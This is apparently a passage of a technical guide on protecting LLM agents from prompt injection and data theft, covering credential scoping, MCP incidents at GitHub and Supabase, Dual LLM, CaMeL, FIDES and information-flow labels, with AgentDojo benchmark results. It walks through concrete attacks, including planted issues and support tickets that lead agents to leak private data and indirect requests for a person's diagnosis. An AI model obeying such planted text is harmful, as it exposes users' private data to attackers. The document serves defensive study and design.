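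Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle, but he expected controlling covert channels to take a lot of resources. He suggested limiting how much they could carry as a less demanding alternative. Lipner agreed in 1975 that controlling them would be demanding. Slides from Portland State University (2007) quote his view that builders could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Covert channels still appear in current products. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported one that could carry commands between different accounts in ChatGPT's sandbox.

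### What the partial remedies miss

Binding a destination to an account works best when the agent needs only one account on a service. The attacks reported by Rehberger and PromptArmor both depended on a key from another account, so this check would have stopped them. It doesn't stop the agent from posting publicly with the user's account, or from writing to a folder that the user shares with an outsider. The builder also needs a separate rule for each service, because some identify the account in a header and others in a cookie or the URL. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read any of these.

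Method and path rules limit which functions the agent can use. Blocking uploads to the Files API would have stopped the Cowork attack as PromptArmor carried it out. But Rehberger had first considered sending the data as chat messages through the attacker's account, and Cowork can't block the function that runs the model. Google is testing a similar idea for web pages. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* describes a setting that lets a site list the URL patterns its pages may contact, and the browser blocks all other connections. Such a pattern is much narrower than a domain, but it doesn't distinguish between customers' accounts that use the same address.

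Size and rate limits reduce how much data can leave. BeyondTrust's method put at most 60 encoded characters (45 bytes of data) in each part of a looked-up name. With one such part per lookup, sending a 30 MB file would take about 670,000 lookups, so even a generous limit would protect the file. But a 40-character cloud credential fits in one lookup. Limits also have to cover more than one session, or the attacker can continue in the next.

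Content scanning looks for sensitive data in outgoing requests. It can be quite good at recognising credentials with a fixed format, but it is much worse at recognising a medical assessment that the model has written in its own words. An attacker can also evade it by having the agent encode the data or split it across several requests. Scanning for any key wouldn't have helped in Cowork either, because legitimate requests to the API also carry a credential, so the scanner would have had to check whose credential each request carried.

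Regular review of the allowlist would have caught the two bad entries. An automatic check can warn an administrator before a listed domain expires, and a person who checks what each domain is for should notice a public request logger. Reviewers need to check what each service does as well as who owns it, because a vendor can add file uploads to a permitted domain at any time. They would have approved api.anthropic.com if they had checked only whether it was trustworthy.

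## How is the data an assistant can read narrowed to its task?

In one session, an injection can steal only data the agent can read, even if the attacker gets past every outbound restriction. Nobody can promise to have closed every route out, so it's worth keeping the agent's access narrow.

Many builders let an assistant read whatever its user can open, which is usually far more than the task needs. An employee may have access to thousands of customer files and open five in a day, and the company relies on her judgement to leave the rest alone. OpenAI uses an example about invoices to show why an agent is different. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Its permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. An employee would have recognised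 the renewal as a new commitment and asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover the case.

In that example the agent misuses its spare permissions by mistake. After an injection, an attacker chooses what to do with them.

### Three identities an agent can act under

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, a login that belongs to the application rather than to a person. The account needs access to everything that any task might require. Because every query comes from the same account, the database can't distinguish a lookup for the customer who wrote in from one caused by an injected instruction. OpenAI advises against giving agents shared or long-lived credentials.

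An agent can instead act with its user's own rights. In *AI Agents Security*, a post on a software developer's blog, Ayende argues that builders should treat an agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the person it represents. A shop's agent could read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, but could make changes only through the interface everyone else uses. If the customer persuaded the agent to request a neighbour's orders, the request would fail, just as it would if he edited the customer number in a web address.

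This works well when the user is a customer. A commenter on the post pointed out that it works much less well when the user is an insider, such as a bank representative or someone in human resources, because the agent then inherits an insider's access. Ayende had made much the same distinction, saying that a fraud on a bank's customer is bad but a fraud on its teller is "a whole different ball game".

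A task-scoped credential is narrower than either. It is a token that is valid only for the resources and actions of one task and expires when the task ends.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the support assistant's company has 50,000 customers, each with one account record and 12 orders, or 650,000 records in all. The employee who supervises the assistant can open the files of the 8,000 customers in her region. The incoming email is about one late parcel.

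| Identity | Records within reach | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 650,000 | 50,000 customers × 13 |
| The employee's rights | 104,000 | 8,000 customers × 13 |
| The customer's rights | 13 | 1 customer × 13 |
| Task-scoped credential | 2 | The account and the late order |

Most of the gain comes from tying the credential to one customer. Narrowing access further, from 13 records to 2, is worth doing if it takes little work, but it protects only that customer's older orders.

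### A token exchange for one email

Here is how the assistant could get such a credential. When the email arrives, the harness matches the sender's address to account 4711 and opens a task. A token service that runs separately from the agent then issues a task token. The token records which agent is running, the customer it acts for (4711), the purpose (answering a delivery question) and the token's expiry time, 15 minutes after issue.

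The harness needs a separate credential to read the database. When the model produces a tool call for the account, the harness presents the task token to the token service and requests that credential. The service compares the request with the task and issues a credential that allows access to read account 4711 and the late order for two minutes. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the context window, but keeps the task token and the database credential out of it.

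Suppose the email also contains an instruction to look up account 9032, and the model produces that tool call. The harness requests a credential, and the token service refuses because the task covers only account 4711. If a bug makes the harness send the query anyway with the credential it already has, the database returns nothing.

OpenAI recommends this kind of exchange, partly because the company can refuse a request before any credential for it exists. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, has had a published specification for token exchange since 2020.

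The arrangement depends on ordinary code choosing the account. If the model supplied the account number when the task opened, an attacker could ask for someone else's account. The sender's address is weak evidence of identity because anyone can forge it, but a forger gains little as long as the harness sends replies only to the address on the account and requests pages only from the company's own site.

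When a task ends, OpenAI treats stopping the agent and cancelling its tokens as separate operations, because tokens that other services have already accepted can remain valid after the agent stops, and work already under way can continue after a token is cancelled. Short lifetimes help if somebody forgets one of these steps.

### Enforcement at the data source

A limit on data access counts as enforced only if it still holds when the model sends a request for data outside it. The most reliable place to enforce the limit is the system that stores the data.

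In a database, row-level security adds a condition to every query on a table, such as requiring the customer number in each row to match the one in the credential. If an injected instruction makes the model request every order in the table, the database returns only that customer's 12 rows instead of all 600,000. Databases usually let some privileged roles skip these conditions, so the protection also depends on which role the agent uses.

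A read-only role stops the agent from changing data. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more broadly than one that writes to production. That is true as far as damage to the data is concerned, but a read-only role doesn't limit how much the agent can read, so it prevents theft only where the stolen data would have left through a write.

A company's document search index typically holds text from many people's files, so the search software has to confirm at the moment of retrieval that the user may read each matching passage before adding it to the context window. Checking the finished answer is too late, because the model may have paraphrased the passage. Relying on permissions copied when the index was built is also risky, because the user may have lost access since then. Even a perfect permission check doesn't protect material the user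 is entitled to read, so it would not have blocked any of what EchoLeak stole.

File access can be narrowed by mounting only the folders a task needs. Anthropic offers three modes for the folder a user shares with Claude Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. If the software checks a path before following symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, a link inside the permitted folder can lead outside it. The software has to follow the link first and then check the destination.

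A line in the system prompt telling the model to look up only the current customer is a probabilistic control, not enforcement, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead. A tool with a customer-number field that the model fills in has the same weakness unless something else checks the number. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase, a database hosting company, describes trying other probabilistic controls. It wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands, tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

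### Keeping credentials away from the model

A thief can use even a narrow credential until it expires, so OpenAI recommends that a credential manager or similar broker hold the long-lived secrets, issue short-lived tokens, and keep both out of the context window. Secrets in files the assistant can read are also a danger, as Anthropic found when a colleague's phishing email got Claude Code to send out cloud credentials.

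Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token for each session with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

Claude Code on the web, which runs coding tasks on Anthropic's servers, has a proxy for Git outside the sandbox. The Git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential made for this purpose. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the push goes to the configured branch. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub only after these checks. Someone who took over the sandbox would not find the real token there.

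Attackers could still use the credential, though. A proxy that signs requests for the agent will also sign any harmful request its rules allow, such as a push of malicious code to a permitted branch. A broker prevents theft of the credential, but preventing its misuse depends on the checks on each request.

### MCP and the credential behind it

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor is a client that connects to one or more MCP servers. Each server is a program that offers a list of tools with descriptions, and the client gives this list to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which carries it out on the underlying service and returns the result.

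The server needs a credential for that service. Often the user supplies one by logging in through OAuth or pasting in a personal access token, a string used in place of a password. MCP standardises how client and server communicate, but what the agent can access depends on that credential. In two well-known cases from 2025, the credential gave the agent much too much access.

### The GitHub case

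Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an attack on a user with one public code repository and several private ones. The researchers put instructions in an issue they filed on the public repository, where anyone could file one. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, through Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, users must approve each tool call in Claude Desktop, but many choose "Always Allow".

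According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account. The attack exploited no bug in GitHub's server. The task was to read the issues of one public repository, but the credential covered all of the user's repositories. A token limited to that public repository would have kept the private data out of the agent's reach, whatever the issue contained.

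Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this by patching the server, and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Ordinary code can enforce this limit by comparing the repositories named in successive tool calls. The company sells a product that does so, so its complaint that tokens are too rigid should be treated with some caution. Still, the limit does let a developer switch projects by starting a new session, without creating a new token. A tool that searches across repositories without naming one would need a separate rule.

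GitHub responded with several measures over the following year. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access keys and blocking calls that contained them. This protection was on by default, and GitHub's documentation still lists it that way, but it would not have caught a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) started removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them, also by default, but visible instructions still get through.

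The December release also added an optional lockdown mode, unrelated to OpenAI's. On public repositories, it hides issues and comments from the assistant if their author doesn't have permission to push code. This would have stopped the May attack, but a maintainer who wants help with bug reports from strangers can't use it.

None of these measures narrows the token. GitHub (2026) advises users of its server to grant minimum scopes and keep separate tokens for separate projects. On GitHub's older "classic" tokens, however, one of the scopes it lists, `repo`, covers every repository the user can access, including private ones. Fine-grained tokens can be limited to individual repositories. Since January 2026 the server has hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit, but GitHub (2026) presents this mainly as a way to reduce clutter. For fine-grained tokens the server shows every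 tool, and the security comes from GitHub's API refusing calls that the token doesn't allow.

GitHub chose a much tighter default for the Copilot cloud agent, which it runs itself. The agent connects to the same MCP server with a token that gives it read-only access to just the current repository. An administrator can substitute a broader token.

### The Supabase case

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes a similar demonstration by researchers at General Analysis. A company keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database, and a developer asks Cursor to list the latest ones. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker. Cursor follows them, reads a private table, and writes its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

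The database had row-level security, but the agent connected under a role called `service_role`, which bypasses it. Supabase objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which "remain[s] fully enforced", though it conceded that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are accurate, and the second is the one that matters to a customer, because row-level security did not restrict the agent's role.

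Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Its documentation already recommended a read-only mode, and Willison (2025) agreed that this would remove the attacker's way of getting the data out, since the theft relied on a database write. But read-only mode still lets the agent read the whole database, so an attacker could get the data out if the same session has another way to send it, such as a tool that fetches web pages.

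Supabase's main advice after the case was never to connect an agent to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. According to the post, people don't follow this advice because many who build software with AI have no separate test system or security team and work directly on the live database.

The settings have improved since, though a developer still has to choose most of them. Supabase recommends limiting the server to one project and using read-only mode, which runs queries as a read-only database user. The connection address its dashboard generates includes both settings, but the plain address includes neither.

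| Setup | What the agent can reach unless someone narrows it |
|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server with the user's token | Whatever the token covers, including write access |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | The current repository, read-only |
| Supabase's MCP server, plain address | All the developer's projects, including write access |
| Supabase's MCP server, dashboard address | One project, read-only |

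Supabase was slower to restrict access tokens. As late as May 2026, its documentation included instructions for developers who set up their own OAuth connection to grant write access to every available scope, because the MCP server didn't support finer permissions. Until August, a personal access token carried all the permissions of its owner's account. Supabase (2026) then began introducing tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, but these didn't work with the MCP server at first.

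Supabase access tokens can now be limited to particular projects and functions. Tokens created in the dashboard are scoped by default, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission each MCP tool requires. Full-access tokens still exist under a "Legacy" label, and they cover even projects created after the token was. Logging in through the browser with Supabase's command-line tool still creates a full-access token. The new permissions don't restrict access by row, so a token that can query a database doesn't by itself separate one customer's records from another's.

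Supabase (2026) now lets larger companies manage Claude's access through their identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. Previously, only an organisation's owners could authorise the connection. Now each employee's queries run with that employee's existing role. This user's-own-rights model is a big improvement on using an owner's access, but an administrator's agent can still reach everything the administrator can.

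### Agent identity in late 2026

Within one company, a builder can set up the whole exchange with existing technology. Between companies, there is no agreed way for an agent to prove what it is, whom it acts for and what its task allows. OpenAI points to a proposal on agent authentication and authorisation by Kasselman and others, but labels it an individual draft, meaning that they have submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, but it is not a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an initiative on agent standards and a project on agent identity.

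Vendors also haven't settled whose identity an agent should act under. OpenAI wants every agent to have an identity distinct from any employee's, so that logs can record which agent acted and on whose authority. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a blend. The token in the parcel example is already a blend, since it names both the agent and the customer. But another company's server would have to understand and trust that token, which for now the two companies have to arrange themselves.

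### What narrow access costs and leaves exposed

Fine-grained scopes take a lot of work. Supabase requires eight separate permissions to read a project's configuration, and three to run the command that links a local folder to a project. When Supabase launched scoped tokens, users couldn't change a token after creating it, so they had to delete it and make another. A developer who keeps getting permission errors will be tempted to grant every permission. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools. Scopes also need review when a service changes, because an update may add a write action to a connector that could only read.

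A task can also change midway and require more data. The customer with the late parcel may mention that it was a gift, ordered from his wife's account. OpenAI advises pausing to get a decision or approval, preferably for a limited time, and never widening access silently. But an attacker could make the same claim, so whoever decides needs evidence from outside the email, such as a confirmation from the wife's registered address. Handling her order as a new task with a fresh context window would be safer still, because text planted in the old context couldn't influence what the assistant does with her record.

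The limit also applies to each session separately. If 300 customers send the assistant a link to the same poisoned page, the attacker gets 300 chances, each to steal one account. Scoped credentials make this much slower than copying the whole database at once, which gives the company time to notice, but they don't limit the total number of accounts stolen.

The record in use also stays exposed. The assistant has to read account 4711 to answer the email, and once the record is in the context window, the database can't control where it goes. Information-flow labels address this problem because they stay with data after an agent has read it. For a coding agent, the exposed data may be the company's most valuable asset, because the one repository the task requires can be the product's entire source code.

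## How can an application be split so that untrusted text never meets secrets and open egress?

Even with a narrow credential, the customer's record and the attacker's email end up in the same context window. Builders can prevent this by splitting the application. One part reads untrusted text, another has the private data or open egress, and ordinary code limits what passes between them. A coarse split separates whole sessions or models, while a finer one labels each piece of data and checks the labels before every tool call.

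### Separate sessions and the one-way switch

The simplest split is to use two sessions with different tools. Suppose a buyer wants to compare suppliers' published prices with her company's own costs. One session browses the web but can't access company files. The other reads the cost figures but has no web access, so she types the published prices into it. An instruction on a supplier's page can't reach the session with the cost figures unless she pastes it there.

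Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised session at most two of three risky properties. An agent can still browse the open internet and use internal systems in the same session if it switches from one to the other and cannot switch back. It starts by browsing without access to private data. When it needs internal systems, the harness grants access and disables external communication for the rest of the session. To satisfy the rule, the harness must also remove any tool that changes state. Text from the web remains in the context window, so a planted instruction could still take effect after the switch, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

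The harness can't safely turn communication back on, because the context window now contains private data as well as untrusted text, and an attacker could use the connection to send that data out. A user who wants to browse again has to start a new session with an empty window. The harness must also stop the final answer from loading outside images, since those requests can send data out too. Even with these restrictions, a planted instruction can make the price comparison wrong.

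### A reader model with no tools

A support assistant can't rely on a person to copy the useful parts of each email from one session to another. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes an automatic version with two models. A privileged model reads only trusted text and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. In the support assistant, the harness would do this.

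Suppose the late-parcel email from account 4711 also instructs the model to send account 9032's details to the attacker's site.

The harness gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return a request type from a list of six and an order number from the 12 orders on the account. The harness rejects any other answer. Even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's text completely, it can't look up an account or open a page. The privileged model then receives something like "late delivery, order 7", requests that order's status and selects a standard reply. The harness sends the reply to the address on the account.

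The attacker can therefore choose only among 6 × 12 = 72 combinations, and the developer can check in advance that none of them causes serious harm.

| Field that crosses the boundary | Permitted values | What a hostile email can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Six categories | Select the wrong category |
| Order number | The 12 orders on the account | Select the wrong order |
| Summary, if the developer adds one | Any text | Carry instructions to the privileged model |

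Six categories won't fit every email, so a developer may well add a free-text summary to the quarantined model's output. That model can write anything in the summary, including a paraphrase of the instructions about account 9032, and the privileged model will read it. The split no longer prevents the injection, even though the quarantined model still has no tools. Willison's rule is that the quarantined model's free text must never reach the privileged model. Fixed categories may reach it because code can validate them.

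The application can still use free text if the privileged model doesn't read it. The harness stores the summary under a name such as $SUMMARY, and the privileged model, which sees only the name, can have the harness show the summary to an employee. The text may still mislead the employee or persuade him to paste data into an outside website.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the product less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

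### Six patterns and what each forbids

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, including Willison's:

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
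|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Tool results may not return to the model, which only picks from a fixed list of actions | Get the wrong listed action picked, through text in the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the list of steps that the model fixed beforehand | Change the contents of a step, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document may not influence how a model handles another | Get his own document misclassified |
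| Dual LLM | The privileged model may not read untrusted text, and the quarantined model may not use tools | Tamper with whatever the quarantined model extracts or writes |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text may not change a program that the model wrote beforehand | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context-minimization | The user's request may not stay in the context window while the model writes its answer | Influence the step that still reads the request |

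In one plan-then-execute example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it sees any calendar entry, so a hostile entry can't add a recipient. It can still change the body of the email.

A fixed plan protects less if its steps are powerful. An assistant whose plan is to find and move files could still be led to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive, so the builder must restrict the arguments of each step as well as the choice of steps.

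Map-reduce gives each document to a separate, isolated model that can return only a very limited answer. To collect a month's invoices, for example, each model reads one file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved that by sending a fake invoice.

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each request to a developer-approved list, though this will block some reasonable questions. If a model has to format the result, they suggest removing the customer's message first, so that the message can't make the model put the result into a malicious link.

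All six patterns prevent the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The researchers accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. The restriction seems reasonable for the support assistant, since most of its emails are about a few subjects. A research assistant that must choose its next step from what it has just read would lose much more of its usefulness.

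### Labels that travel with the data

The patterns separate whole models or stages. Information-flow labels allow finer separation, because the harness attaches them to individual pieces of data and carries them along as the agent uses the data.

An integrity label records who may have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. *SPA* (2026) traces integrity labels to Biba's security model, in which untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy input, and confidentiality labels to Bell and LaPadula's, in which sensitive data should not flow to unauthorised destinations.

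When an agent mixes data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. For two items with integrity I and permitted readers R, the combined label is:

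(I₁, R₁) ⊔ (I₂, R₂) = (the less trusted of I₁ and I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Before a consequential tool call that sends data, ordinary code then applies two tests:

permit the call only if I = trusted and recipients ⊆ R

The integrity test blocks actions that an outsider may have caused, and the confidentiality test blocks disclosures to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. The second test alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what the injection can do.

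In the support assistant, with one label for the whole context window, the hostile email would produce this trace:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness adds the company's instructions | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| 2. The harness adds the email | Untrusted, customer and support staff | Untrusted, customer and support staff |
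| 3. The harness adds the account record | Trusted, customer, support and billing staff | Untrusted, customer and support staff |
| 4. The model requests the attacker's page, with the record in the address | Recipient is the site's owner | The harness refuses the call |

The request in step 4 fails both tests. It would fail whatever the email's wording was, because the tests look only at the labels.

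In the same trace, a reply to the customer passes the confidentiality test. But if the company counts sending email as a consequential action, the reply fails the integrity test, so reading the email prevents the assistant from answering it.

### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping some tool results out of the context window. When a result has a more restrictive label than the window, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Results that wouldn't change the window's label go in as usual, so the model sees more than it would under Willison's original scheme.

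In one FIDES example, a user asks for a summary of his three latest emails to be sent as a Slack message. FIDES stores the emails in a variable. The main model has an isolated model summarize them into a second variable, then passes that variable to the Slack tool. The main model never reads the emails, so the choice of tool and recipient stays trusted, although the message is untrusted. An attacker could still make the summary false or empty.

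Some tasks depend on what the emails contain, such as creating a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. For these, the isolated model can return a yes or no, and the main model reads only that answer. Because each answer carries at most one bit, a policy may let it influence a consequential action. The bits add up over a session, however, so a builder who relies on this exception should also limit the number of answers.

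*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that addresses a flaw in Willison's two-model scheme. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the injection.

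CaMeL's privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in restricted Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value, so an address extracted from an email stays labeled as coming from an untrusted source. Before the program sends anything, a policy checks the recipient. If the address is already known and trusted, the message can go out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

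The quarantined model's task is easier, so the model can be small enough to run on the user's machine. If it runs there, the company that runs the privileged model never sees the user's emails or files.

Both guarantees have limits. DeepMind's researchers say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may get tired of approval requests and accept them all. FIDES depends on correct labels, which are sometimes guesses. For example, it treats an email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it, although someone may have shared the email more widely. Its confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows of data, not what an observer could infer from the agent's decisions or timing.

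### What the AgentDojo results show

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates workspace, Slack, travel and banking applications. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal in the same application gives 629 security cases. A later version has over 900 such cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

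The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Code then inspects the final state of the application, for instance to see whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool the judge too. They report three rates:

- how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack
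- how often it completes the task correctly during an attack
- how often the attacker achieves his goal

Task completion during an attack can be a misleading measure of a defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an attack in which the injected text overwrites the contents of a bill, so the agent can't pay it whatever defence is used.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without label checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With label checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The benchmark had counted three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers removed these after manual inspection. The cases removed across the systems included actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered text.

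The researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels couldn't miss an attack in the test. A company has to guess which fields an outsider might write to. The zero result is therefore good evidence that the code enforces the labels, but it doesn't show how often real labels would be wrong.

Task completion without attacks is more informative:

| Application | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
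|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four applications, an ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed about 50% under the same checks, a gain of 8 percentage points that the paper emphasises. A company that replaced an unchecked agent with FIDES, using this model, would still have completed about two fifths fewer tasks.

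Some of that loss is intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary tool calls. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, did better. With o1 and the checks on, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points, and in the travel application it completed 68% of tasks instead of 41%. Newer models will probably further reduce the loss caused by model errors, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

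DeepMind's researchers claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, and the standard attack succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. But on four of the five models tested, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in task completion when there was no attack. *AutoDojo* notes that if a system tracks information flow and its policies are correct, rewording an injection can't defeat it.

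### Labels spread until little is permitted

Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces afterwards may also be labelled sensitive, and the harness blocks more and more of its work. Security researchers call this label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitivity labels spread between agents, without using a language model. The simulation assigned random tasks of 20 tool calls to five agents, and each agent permanently kept the most sensitive label it had received. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls under a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. This happened because the coordinator picked up the label and passed it on with its later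 messages.

A builder can therefore reduce the spread by letting agents communicate directly, dividing the work among more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a way to remove labels.

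One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports removing 50.0% of label creep for an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, at an episode miss rate of 3.9%, while almost all attacks kept their labels. This makes the agent much more useful. But because the decision to drop a label depends on an estimate instead of a fixed rule, the system can drop one it should have kept, and an attacker can look for text that the estimate misses.

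### Releasing data takes judgement

Sometimes the agent has to make an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information, from endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Code can apply an exception, but it can't easily decide whether the exception is appropriate. Knowing how strongly some text influenced an action isn't enough to decide that either. *GIF* (2026) points out that untrusted text may be harmless task data and that the user's request may require private information, so it tests a language model as the final judge.

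The difficulty is clearest in an experiment by Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They studied personal assistants that outsiders ask for other people's private information, without using prompt injection. In one scenario, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. The researchers designed three indirect requests:

- Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in.
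- Emily lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors, so whatever remains is true.
- Emily asks by email for the single word "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

One existing defence was a system prompt with a strict procedure for obtaining Mark's consent. With this prompt, the model leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of sensitive items under earlier attacks, but 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% under these three. The model often didn't detect a request for information, so it didn't start the procedure.

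Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, in which code outside the model intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. The code tracks which protected records the agent has read and who may receive them. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model gets only those records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". Leaks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% with the consent procedure and 75.9% with the simplest prompt they tested.

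FlowSeal's code guarantees that the check takes place, but a model still produces the answer. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. With a rule that always allowed unknown recipients, leaks under the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. FlowSeal therefore relied mostly on the model to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones.

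FlowSeal was also too cautious when disclosure was appropriate. In a test where the owner would agree if asked, it delivered the authorised records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. Its agent asked for consent less often than theirs did.

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so these results don't show how FlowSeal would perform against it. An injected instruction might get the agent to write text aimed at the checking model. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as running its checks in ordinary code. Shim and colleagues say it relies on its language model for enforcement, but they did not test it.

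A more cautious design would let a model block a release but never approve one. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses classifiers only to veto an action or refer it for review. Each approval covers a single release of exact content to an exact recipient, so an injected instruction can't reuse it for another record. Someone must still decide each exception, which becomes impractical if exceptions are common.

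### Decisions can leak

Even with correct labels, an agent can leak private data through its decisions. For example, its decision to download a package can reveal a company sale.

Costa and colleagues accept this leak deliberately, because a guarantee that also covered decisions would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that could read private data. They argue that tracking direct flows is enough to stop most practical injection attacks, and that browsers and phone systems have made the same compromise.

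That is reasonable for long documents but less so for a name or a short code, which an attacker could extract through a series of choices, as happened with Claude's web-fetching tool.

### Memory and sub-agents can rejoin the zones

A split protects data only while every route between the zones enforces the restrictions. Stored memory often doesn't, because a saved note can carry text from a hostile page into a later session that has access to accounts. A note from a private session may also contain customer data that a later browsing session can send out.

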